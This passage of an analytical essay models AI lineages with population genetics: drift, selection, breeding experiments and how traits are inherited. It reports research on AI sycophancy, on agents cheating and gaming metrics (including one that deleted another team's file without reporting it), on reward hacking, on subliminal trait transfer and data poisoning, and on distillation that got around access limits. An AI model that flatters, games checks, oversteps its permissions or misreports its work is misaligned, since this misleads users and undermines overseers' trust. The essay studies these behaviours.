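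These estimates are rough. In the year to January 2026, Gemini's usage relative to ChatGPT's rose 5.6-fold by the web traffic figures in Search Engine Journal, but only 2.6-fold by the app shares that Fortune (2026) took from the analytics company Apptopia. ChatGPT's current share is also uncertain. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives it over four fifths of web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, far more than its share of web visits.

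Similarweb's tracker also omits use through APIs, the interfaces that let other software call a model. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, puts API sales at about 45% of Anthropic's revenue. Traffic shares are even more erratic over short periods. PPC Land reports that Claude's share rose from 6.0% to 8.9% in one month of 2026, an s of about 0.5 relative to all its rivals combined, but a month of data is too little to distinguish a lasting advantage from a burst of publicity.

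Even perfect data on shares would measure only the advantage of a whole product. Gemini's growth reflects its price, speed, abilities and brand, as well as Google's promotion of it through Android and its office software. A successor does not inherit that promotion through its weights. Two products differ in many ways, so a single comparison cannot show which differences mattered. An experiment can isolate the effect of one trait by changing it and holding the model fixed.

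### How much users prefer flattery

Several research groups have run such experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users when the facts do not warrant it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 2,405 people to consider interpersonal conflicts. Some received answers that endorsed the user's actions, and others received answers that disapproved. People who received endorsing answers rated the quality of the answers 9–15% higher and their own likelihood of returning 13% higher. If that 13% were a reproductive advantage, it would be just above the threshold for ten lineages. But it is a difference in stated intentions on a rating scale, and the experiment compared two opposite styles without a neutral one.

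In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, without labels, and chose which to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time. If the other two split the rest equally, it was 2.4 times as popular as either, which is a selective advantage (s) of 1.4. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

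Two other studies started from ordinary models, which already flatter users, and did not find that people wanted more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people advice from GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 on 30 kinds of decision, such as investing or sharing money. In normal conversations, 62% of the considerations the models raised supported what the person was already inclined to do. Telling the models to be more sycophantic raised this to 77%, and the share of people who wanted to use the same chatbot again fell by 1.5 percentage points, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

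*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an unmodified GPT-5.4-mini with two sycophantic versions and one told to put accuracy first. Under repeated pressure from a simulated user, the accurate version got 82% of answers right, the unmodified one 60% and the most sycophantic one 9%. Real users found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the unmodified one, but each of the two studies had about 50 people per version and could easily have missed a preference of a few per cent.

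Users may like flattery up to roughly its present level and gain little from more, which would reconcile these results. Biologists call selection for an intermediate value stabilising selection. In this case, s is positive when a model blunter than its rivals becomes warmer, and near zero or negative when a model of typical warmth does. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend in sycophancy since 2024, which is consistent with this explanation. The preference that Ibrahim and colleagues found for a sycophantic AI over a neutral one may be specific to personal advice, where much of what people want is to feel understood.

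Developers also train models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three such datasets. When two answers differed in how far they validated the user, people preferred the more validating one about 59% of the time in two of the datasets and 52% in the third, often because the user was right. On mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the more validating answer led by 23 percentage points in one dataset and trailed by 2 in another. Training can use tens of thousands of such comparisons, so even a weak preference can shape a model with little interference from chance, but the same preference could be far too weak to decide between ten lineages.

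### The case of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. OpenAI launched it because of those users' reactions and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

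Users' ratings in the trial favoured the flattering version, though OpenAI did not publish by how much. OpenAI still withdrew that version completely within five days, which amounts to a selection coefficient of −1. Competition between lineages played no direct part, since training produced the extra sycophancy and OpenAI removed it by going back to an earlier version of the same model.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the protest, written by only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described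 relying on it for work. Many people also objected to losing the choice of model.

A small group had thus completely changed the model's survival while hardly affecting its share of use. The selection was positive and strong, but not clearly for sycophancy. People wanted a familiar style, a working routine or the right to choose, and any model used for a year can gain that kind of loyalty. Among Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who did not know which model they had used, GPT-5.2 was more popular than GPT-4o by 5.6 percentage points.

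In September, after restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation turned sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. This selected only weakly against GPT-4o overall, but the effect was concentrated in conversations where its warmth mattered most.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) gave as one reason that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, although by then it was no longer the default and had to be selected manually. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes another revolt among its users, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. GPT-4o had lost on both share and survival, but it still influenced later models. OpenAI says feedback from its supporters "directly shaped" the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and the controls that let users adjust ChatGPT's warmth. Because the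 developer chose to carry a popular trait forward after the model itself had almost no users, this change belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation.

Outside ChatGPT, other companies' software can still call GPT-4o through OpenAI's API until 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a campaigner's proposal that OpenAI publish the retired model's weights. If OpenAI agreed, anyone could copy and modify GPT-4o, and its survival would no longer depend on OpenAI.

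### From a product's advantage to a trait's

Suppose a product gains 50% on its rivals per generation, and one disposition accounts for 2% of that gain. The disposition's s is then 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, a tenth of the drift threshold for ten lineages. It would have to account for a fifth of the gain to reach the threshold. Even 2% of Gemini's estimated one-year advantage of 4.3 would be below the threshold, at 0.03 if the contributions multiply or 0.09 if they add.

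The 2% is an assumption, but Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest a similar order of magnitude. If half of their participants would otherwise have wanted the same chatbot again, a fall of 1.5 percentage points corresponds to an s of −0.03. None of the 102 other models was as sycophantic as the version that produced this fall, so real rivals differ less in sycophancy. If they differ by a fifth as much and the effect is proportional, s is about −0.006.

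Personal advice could be an exception. The s of 1.4 from Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment applies to a choice between responses that differed only in style. If conversations about personal advice determined 5% of people's choices between general-purpose products, the overall advantage would be about 0.07. Such conversations might determine nearly all choices between companion apps, and selection for flattery would then be far above the threshold.

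### Spread by association

A trait can also spread because it belongs to a successful product, a process geneticists call hitchhiking. If a lineage with a 50% advantage in a population of ten also has a disposition that lowers its fitness by 1%, Kimura's formula puts its chance of taking over at 62% instead of 63%. If the lineage does take over, the disposition spreads with it. A variant with only the 1% disadvantage would have a 9% chance of taking over.

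Like a trait that developers don't measure, a hitchhiking trait is favoured on average only if something links it to success. User ratings could create this link, since training on them can make a product both more useful and more flattering. But a developer can break the link in a way that an organism cannot. OpenAI withdrew the April update but kept GPT-4o, and later built some of GPT-4o's warmth into other models as an adjustable setting.

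### Short periods of strong selection

A trait with a tiny average advantage can still face intense selection for a short time. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require audits of sycophancy before release. A rule that blocked every model above some level of sycophancy would give those models an s of −1, however much users liked them. If carriers of a trait left half as many successors for just one generation, that would cancel about 70 generations of a 1% advantage, or about 26 years at OpenAI's recent pace of base models.

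This is a good reply to the claim that selection can never matter because everyday advantages are small. It gives less support to predictions about the direction of selection, which would require knowing which incidents and laws will come. Competitors may also share the fault that causes an incident. Every model that Conlon and Schwardmann tested, for example, was sycophantic to some degree. A model that suffers a scandal may then just have been unlucky, in which case its loss of users to equally faulty rivals would be drift.

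## What selection can do in a dozen generations

A large population does not make up for having few generations, because selection takes time. In a population of a million, a 1% advantage is 10,000 times the drift threshold. But if a tenth of that population carries a variant with this advantage, its share rises to only about 11% after a dozen generations.

### How fast an advantage spreads

The estimates from market shares used the rule that selection multiplies a variant's odds, p/(1 − p), by 1 + s each generation. The rule follows from dividing the carriers' expected share of the next generation, p(1 + s)/(1 + sp), by the non-carriers' share, (1 − p)/(1 + sp). Without drift, T generations multiply the odds by (1 + s)^T.

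A variant that starts in one of ten lineages has odds of 1 to 9. The table shows how far it would spread with different selective advantages if chance played no part.

| Advantage s | Share after 12 generations | Generations to reach 50% | Generations to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 221 | 442 |
| 5% | 17% | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 26% | 23 | 46 |
| 20% | 50% | 12 | 24 |
| 44% | 90% | 6 | 12 |

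For a variant to grow from 10% of the population to half, its odds must rise ninefold. Over twelve generations, that requires an advantage of 9^(1/12) − 1, or about 20%, per generation. Reaching 90% in the same time requires an 81-fold rise in the odds, or an advantage of about 44% per generation.

Counting generations differently does not change these results, as long as s is measured per generation as counted. Twelve generations at 20% are equivalent to 36 generations at 6.3%. Splitting one big release into three small ones does not increase the total effect of selection unless each small release faces as much competition as the big one did. The split can increase drift, however, because every extra round of random replacement adds noise.

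Biologists described this time limit long before anyone applied it to AI. Kimura cites a calculation by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, which assumed an infinite population and therefore no genetic drift. Haldane found that mammals have too few offspring for selection to replace old variants with better ones much faster than one every 300 generations.

### When the effect would be visible

After T generations, drift alone gives the variant's share a variance of p(1 − p)·(1 − (1 − 1/N_e)^T). For a variant that starts at 10% in a population with N_e = 10, the typical random change over twelve generations is about 25 percentage points. In the table, a 10% advantage adds 16 points over the same period, and a 1% advantage adds one point.

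The table also overstates the effect of selection in a population this small. A neutral variant that starts in one member out of ten disappears within twelve generations about four times in five, after which selection cannot act on it. When such losses are included, a 10% advantage raises the average share from 10% to about 18%, rather than 26%.

The comparison of totals behind the drift threshold also gives a rough rule for when selection becomes visible. With p(1 − p) treated as constant, the effect of selection, T·s·p(1 − p), exceeds the typical random change, √(T·p(1 − p)/N_e), when

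s > 1/√(p(1 − p)·N_e·T).

With ten lineages and twelve generations, the rule gives a required advantage of about 30% when the starting share is 10%, and about 18% when it is one half. These are low standards of evidence, since a change as large as the typical random one is not surprising. Requiring a change twice that size doubles the advantage needed.

The next table compares this rule with the drift threshold and the time limit, again for a variant that starts at 10%. The last column leaves out drift.

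| N_e | Drift threshold | s for a visible effect in 12 generations | s to reach half the population in 12 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | about 30% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3% | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 20% |

In a large enough population, weak selection can be detected even when its effect is too small to matter. With N_e = 1,000, a 1% advantage is ten times the drift threshold but still too small to detect after a dozen generations. With N_e = 1,000,000, an observer with perfect data could detect a 0.1% advantage in that time, but it would have moved the share by only a tenth of a percentage point.

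The rule becomes unreliable once T is as large as N_e, because by then many variants have been fixed or lost and further generations add little. In a version that allows for this loss of variation, the required advantage levels off at 1/(N_e·√(p(1 − p))), which is 2/N_e for a variant with a starting share of one half, rather than falling towards zero as the simple rule implies. Twelve generations are already too many for the simple rule when N_e is 10. For a starting share of 10%, the corrected required advantage is 39%, compared with 30% under the simple rule.

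Large advantages cause an error in the other direction. At s = 30%, the rule gives a gain from selection of 32 percentage points, whereas the odds formula gives 62, because p(1 − p) grows as the variant spreads. A standard deviation is also a poor summary when the variant is lost in most histories and fixed in a few. For ten lineages, the rule therefore supports only rough conclusions. An advantage of a few per cent would have no visible effect in a dozen generations, while one of 100% probably would.

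### How long a takeover takes

Lo and Zhao's lower bound on the time a rare type needs to catch up with its rival ignores drift, so it reflects only the limit that time places on selection. For a type outnumbered nine to one with a constant 1% advantage, the bound is 221 generations, the same as in the first table.

Lo and Zhao take a generation, meaning one cycle of training and deployment, to last three months to a year, so the 221 generations would take 55 to 221 years. The choice of unit also affects the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours, because they define both the chance of a shared failure and the cost of helping per cycle.

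The simulated populations typically needed 600 to 2,200 generations to adjust after human control ended, which would take 150 to 550 years with three-month cycles and four times as long with yearly ones. These populations started with 101 types, which differed in how often they helped people. Selection slows as such a population approaches the best mix, because a type close to the optimum grows almost as fast as the optimal type.

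When selection starts slowly, the early generations may not show where it is heading. The simulated populations were still mostly helpful after 50 generations, but selection was moving one of them toward a helpful share of 20%, below the one third that people needed to avoid long-run decline. Someone who watched only the first dozen generations would have been wrongly reassured.

Shared failures make the path noisy even without drift. Over k generations, the fluctuations they cause in the log ratio of two types' sizes grow in proportion to √k, while the effect of selection grows in proportion to k. Noise can therefore obscure selection in a short record, as in the Wright–Fisher model, but adding more instances does not reduce this noise.

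### The breeder's equation

Animal and plant breeding is the best evidence that a dozen generations can be enough. Breeders often work with a few dozen parents and still change a trait greatly within ten or twenty generations. They predict the result with the breeder's equation,

R = h²·S.

The selection differential, S, is the difference in a trait's average between the chosen parents and their whole generation. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that offspring inherit from their parents. The response, R, is the resulting change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

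LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* illustrates the equation with a maize-breeding experiment in Illinois. In 1897, the kernels averaged 4.78% oil. The 24 plants chosen as parents averaged 5.2%, and their offspring averaged 5.1%. S was 0.42 percentage points and R was 0.32, which gives a heritability of about 0.76.

The selection differential equals the covariance between the trait and relative reproductive success, which is the selection term in the Price equation. The breeder's equation multiplies it by heritability because offspring inherit only part of their parents' superiority. If heritability and the selection differential stayed constant, twelve generations would produce twelve times the response of one.

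### Robertson's limit

In a small population, drift gradually uses up the variation that breeders need. The geneticist Alan Robertson worked out the consequences in 1960. *The limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse* (Roberts, 1966) explains that, in Robertson's theory, the total response is 2N_e times the response in the first generation.

Drift removes an average of 1/(2N_e) of the genetic variation in each generation of a diploid population. If the response to selection shrinks in proportion, each generation's gain is 1 − 1/(2N_e) times the previous one. The gains form a geometric series that sums to 2N_e times the first gain. With N_e = 10, the limit is 20 times the first gain. Twelve generations produce about 9.2 times the first gain, compared with 12 times if drift removed nothing, so drift reduces the total by less than a quarter.

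AI models are closer to haploid organisms, in which drift removes variation twice as fast as in diploids. The total response to selection would then be limited to ten times the first generation's response. It would reach about 7.2 times after twelve generations, which is still large despite the greater loss to drift.

Robertson's result assumes that the effects of different genes add up and that selection on each gene is weak. It also counts only the variation present at the start. New mutations and dominance, where one copy of a gene masks the other, can each take the total well beyond the limit. Stronger selection can exhaust the useful variation sooner, so the total falls short of the limit.

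That seems to have happened in the mice that Roberts reviewed. Five lines with comparable histories had effective sizes of about 15 to 19. They stopped responding to selection after 11 to 26 generations, when their average weight or growth had moved 2 to 5.6 standard deviations from its starting point. Half of the response came in the first four to ten generations. Under Robertson's theory, this could take up to 1.4N_e generations, a limit of at least 20 in these lines. The speed suggests that the lines stopped responding because selection had fixed most of the favourable variants, not because drift had eliminated them.

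A smaller population need not be a disadvantage over a few decades. In the simulated plant-breeding programmes of *Optimal cross selection for long-term genetic gain in two-part programs*, progress over 20 years rose steeply with N_e up to about ten and fell beyond that. Keeping more parents preserves more variation but means accepting some weaker ones. Keeping too few also slows progress, and the programmes that simply took the best candidates had effective sizes as low as 2.6.

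### Tame foxes

The best-known breeding experiment on behaviour began in Novosibirsk in 1959, when the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started breeding silver foxes for tameness. His first foxes were 30 males and 100 females, most from a fur farm in Estonia. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the first 40 years. Experimenters repeatedly offered each pup food by hand and tried to stroke it, then scored its behaviour when it reached maturity. In the later years, they allowed only 4–5% of males and about 20% of females to breed.

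By the sixth generation, some foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, and the team had to add an "elite" category for them. Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* reports that 2% of foxes in that generation were elite. According to Trut, the share rose to 18% by the tenth generation and 35% by the twentieth. After 30 to 35 generations, it was 70–80%.

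The team did not train the foxes and kept their contact with people brief. To separate inheritance from upbringing, researchers gave newborn pups to foster mothers and transplanted embryos between females that reacted differently to people. They estimated that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how foxes defended themselves against an experimenter.

The fox population was larger than ten frontier lineages. Thirty males and 100 females have an effective size of about 92 by the standard formula for an unequal sex ratio. The team also brought in foxes from commercial farms, which kept inbreeding coefficients between 0.02 and 0.07. In a closed population with N_e = 10, the coefficient would reach about 0.40 after ten generations. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what selection can do in a short time than of what it can do in a tiny population.

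Belyaev's foxes came from captive-bred stock. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord et al., 2019) traces their ancestry to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Photographs and records suggest that these foxes were unusually friendly. Belyaev therefore selected among existing differences, which explains why behaviour changed within ten generations. His attempt to repeat the experiment with wild otters ended after few of them bred in captivity.

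Lord and colleagues mainly dispute a different claim, that selection for tameness alone produced floppy ears, patchy coats and other features of domestic animals. Some of these features had already appeared on the Canadian farms, and drift could explain other differences between the selected and unselected foxes. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a published reply, accepts some points about the foxes' origins but rejects the wider conclusion about domestic animals. *Fear and Foxes* adds that appearance may have influenced the experimenters' choice of breeding pairs. These criticisms give little reason to doubt that selection made the foxes tamer.

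Behaviour can change over generations for reasons other than selection, so a selection experiment needs an unselected control group. *Combined change of behavioral traits for domestication and gene‐networks in mice* reports an experiment that bred mice for tameness over 16 generations and kept unselected control groups. The controls' behaviour changed too, so only the difference between the selected and control groups could show the effect of selection.

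### Longer legs and oilier maize

*An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment for longer limbs* (Castro, Yancoskie and colleagues, 2019) describes three lines of mice, each started with 14 pairs. In two replicate lines, the researchers bred from the 15–20% of offspring with the longest shinbones for their body size. In the third, the control, they chose the parents at random. After 20 generations, the shinbones had become about 13% longer in both selected lines, a change of 5.3 standard deviations in one and 4.8 in the other. The control line showed no trend.

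The effective size of these lines was in the forties. *Standing variation and new mutations both contribute to a fast response* describes a maize experiment with smaller populations, which selected ten plants per generation for early or late flowering. Effective sizes were mostly between 8 and 20, after falling as low as 3 in an early generation. The populations still responded quickly, even though they came from inbred lines, which have little variation. New mutations supplied part of the variation that selection acted on.

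The Illinois maize experiment continued selection for much longer. Starting in 1896, breeders selected separate lines for high and low oil and for high and low protein, all from a single population. *The Effects of Selection* (1915), a short report, describes the results of up to 17 years of selection, at one generation a year. Protein had risen from 10.9% to 14.83% in the high line and fallen to 7.71% in the low one. The two lines can be compared with each other because they had a common origin, but neither replaces an unselected control.

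Oil content in the high-oil line rose from 4.7% in 1896 to 22.1% in 2004, according to LibreTexts. At that average pace, a dozen generations would raise it by about 1.9 percentage points, or two fifths of its starting value. The low-oil line stopped changing when it had almost no oil left.

*Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* recounts that the low lines responded rapidly when breeders reversed the direction of selection after 48 generations. Decades of selection in a closed population had therefore not used up the variation. The large number of genes involved helps to explain this. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference in oil content, and none accounted for more than 2% of it.

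The total rise of 17.4 percentage points is about 54 times the gain of 0.32 between 1897 and the next generation. Under Robertson's limit, a rise this large requires an effective size of at least 27, slightly more than the 24 parents chosen in 1897. A single year's gain is too uncertain for a firm conclusion, but the comparison is consistent with new mutations having added to the original variation.

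### Why breeding works where weak selection fails

Selection by breeders is far stronger than selection from a small everyday advantage. Consider a hypothetical diploid population with N_e = 10 and a trait with a heritability of 0.35, the figure for the foxes. If a breeder keeps the best fifth of each generation, the chosen parents average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. The response over twelve generations is 1.4 × 0.35 × 9.2, or about 4.5 standard deviations, with 9.2 in place of 12 because drift removes 5% of the genetic variance each generation. Drift would typically move the average by about 0.6 standard deviations in the same time, so the effect of selection is about eight times as large.

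Now suppose that no one chooses the parents, and individuals one standard deviation above the mean leave 1% more offspring. With the population size and heritability unchanged, the selection differential falls from 1.4 standard deviations to 0.01, and the response over the same twelve generations falls to 0.03. Drift is then about 18 times as large as the effect of selection.

Breeders also benefit from selecting on a trait that many genes influence. LibreTexts describes a simulation in which the average individual carries 100 gene copies that increase a trait and the average selected parent carries 108, so the frequency of a typical favourable gene rises only from 50% to 54%. Chance can easily reverse such a small change in any one gene, but over many genes the random changes partly cancel while the effects of selection add up.

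Castro and colleagues found eight regions in the genomes of their mice where selection had probably caused large changes in gene frequencies. Six changed strongly in only one of the two selected lines, although both lines had started with the favourable variants. The two regions that changed in both lines had the largest estimated advantages, above 30%, though they warn that these may be overestimates. So drift strongly influenced which genes spread, but both lines ended up with longer legs.

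This advantage depends on sexual reproduction, which recombines favourable genes from different parents. Recombination explains how the mice ended up about five standard deviations above their starting average, far higher than any founder was likely to have been. In a population that only copies its members whole, selection alone cannot raise the average above the best existing member. To match what breeders achieve, AI lineages would need new heritable variation in every generation or a way to combine traits from different models.

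## What models inherit from predecessors and rivals

Selection accumulates only to the extent that successors resemble their predecessors. Suppose a model differs from the average of its field, and each successor keeps 90% of its predecessor's difference. After 12 generations, 28% of the original difference remains. If each successor keeps only half, 0.02% remains, so the early rounds of selection have almost no lasting effect. Yudkowsky thought corporations barely evolve for this reason. AI developers can copy a model's weights perfectly, but they often start again with new weights and pass on other things instead.

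### Channels of inheritance

Models inherit more through weights than through any other channel. When a developer continues training an existing model, the new model keeps everything that the training doesn't overwrite. OpenAI and Anthropic seldom say which of their releases share a base model. DeepSeek is more open, and has said that it built its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, on the base version of DeepSeek-V3. A model pretrained from random weights inherits nothing through this channel.

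Training data can carry traits across the break between one model and the next. The leading American developers do not publish their datasets, but they probably reuse much of the data. Some of it comes from earlier models. Gilestro cites cases in which models generated over 98% of the data used for alignment, the stage that teaches a model how to behave. Developers also use distillation, training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that frontier companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

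A training method can recreate a trait even when a new model inherits no weights or data from earlier ones. If a company kept rewarding its models for users' thumbs-up ratings, each new model might learn to flatter users, as GPT-4o did in April 2025. Outsiders learn about training methods mainly from technical reports, and Chinese open-weight developers tend to publish more detail than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

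Written specifications are the easiest channel of inheritance to follow. OpenAI's published Model Spec and Anthropic's published constitution describe how models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of the reasons behind them. Such a text can outlast any set of weights, but it records only the developer's intentions, so it can't establish what a model learned.

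Staff carry know-how from one model to the next and between companies. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. Of the ways models inherit from one another, this is the closest to what Yudkowsky described in corporations, and the least faithful.

### Resemblance in cheating rates

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published comparable measurements of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the average rate over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in a shared cache. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

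| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |

Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon 11 weeks apart, yet Flash cheated about eight times as often. If Neon descended from Flash, it inherited little of Flash's tendency to cheat. Heritability could still be high, because it concerns differences within a population. If every developer cut cheating by the same proportion, the average would fall sharply, but the lineage that cheated most would still cheat most, and heritability would be high. Estimating heritability requires giving the same test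 to predecessors and successors from many lineages.

Neon's descent from Flash is also doubtful. Flash is Google's mid-sized tier, while Neon is one of its most capable models. Developers often derive smaller models from larger ones, so the two may share an ancestor without either being the other's parent. Smaller models may also cheat more because they fail more often when they attempt tasks honestly, or because their developer trained them differently. But GPT-6.2 Sol is cheaper than Astra and cheats about as rarely, so a lower tier does not always mean more cheating.

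Google's high misbehavior rates extended beyond the Flash tier. *Benchmark Shows AI Agents Will Game Their Own Metrics When Under Pressure* describes a test in which doing the right thing conflicts with hitting a performance target. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a top-tier model, misbehaved in 71.4% of cases, compared with 1.3% for Claude Opus 4.5. This makes a real change between Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 more plausible, although the two tests measure different things.

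Within Anthropic's Opus tier, the rate fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5 (confidence interval 1.2% to 7.8%). So replacing a model with its successor in the same tier can remove much of the tendency.

The evidence of family resemblance is weak. In an illustrative calculation, differences between developers account for about 41% of the variance in cheating rates among the eight OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in the table. Assigning the models to developers at random, in groups of the same sizes, would give 29% on average. Without Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures are 55% and 33%.

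An earlier test by the UK's AI Security Institute found more resemblance. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 cheated on cybersecurity tasks in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, compared with 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. With 475 runs per model, chance could easily explain the differences among the three OpenAI models. The gap of about four percentage points between the two companies' averages is harder to attribute to chance.

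OpenAI's models therefore cheated more than Anthropic's on the British test and less on Gray Swan's. Either the ranking reversed between generations or it depends on the test. Cheating rates do vary between tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one benchmark.

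Even a consistent resemblance between models would not show which channel produced it. The Novosibirsk researchers gave fox pups to foster mothers to separate inheritance from upbringing. The AI equivalent would be to train one company's base model with another company's methods, but no one has published such an experiment with leading closed models.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Small experiments can isolate one channel of inheritance, the outputs of an earlier model. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered what they called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the procedure in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers.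 After filtering out faulty sequences, they trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of those that remained. They trained a control student on numbers from a teacher that had not received the instruction.

The students often came to prefer their teacher's animal, though the numbers contained no reference to it. Some effects were very large. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, a version of Alibaba's Qwen named him as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But some animals became less popular after training, chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers did, and the French model Ministral hardly changed.

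Cloud's group attributed the effect to shared starting weights. If teacher and student begin with the same weights, learning to imitate any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. The effect would then occur only between closely related models, and some later tests support this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three animal preferences did not transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, an openly developed model.

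Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the restriction is not absolute. They trained many pairs of small models on number sequences and counted the students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students did so, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and pretraining data order, 19% did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, 14% did so, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

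Transfer also depends on the kind of data. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word instead of from finished text, the preference transferred between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and related models had no consistent advantage. A developer has those probabilities for its own models and for open-weight ones, but a rival that buys access to a closed model mostly sees finished text.

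Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) ties the effect to a form of training that adjusts a small set of added weights, but Tang and colleagues also produced it by training all the weights of a small model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) leaves closed frontier models to future work. Experiments so far show that filtering data for visible signs of a trait does not reliably stop a model from inheriting it, and that finished text transmits such traits mainly within a lineage.

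### Copying between rivals

Horizontal transfer, the passing of traits between lineages, is common in AI. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released models that it had built from the weights of Qwen or Meta's Llama and trained on R1's outputs to reason as R1 does.

Other cases involve copying without permission. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access limits to harvest outputs, according to Just Security. The practice extends beyond these companies. Reuters reviewed more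 than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' outputs (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

Distillation does not necessarily transmit every trait. Moonshot sought to copy Claude's reasoning, tool use and coding. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists a Moonshot model among the worst cheaters in Gray Swan's test, so Moonshot may have copied Claude's abilities without its lower tendency to cheat. But Moonshot copied earlier versions of Claude, which may have cheated more than Fable 5.2 does.

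Lineages can also become similar without copying one another directly. They adopt the same published methods and train on much of the same web, which contains a growing amount of text from earlier models. Even a small amount of shared text can make them more alike. Gilestro cites a finding that about 250 documents can install a rare behaviour in models of very different sizes.

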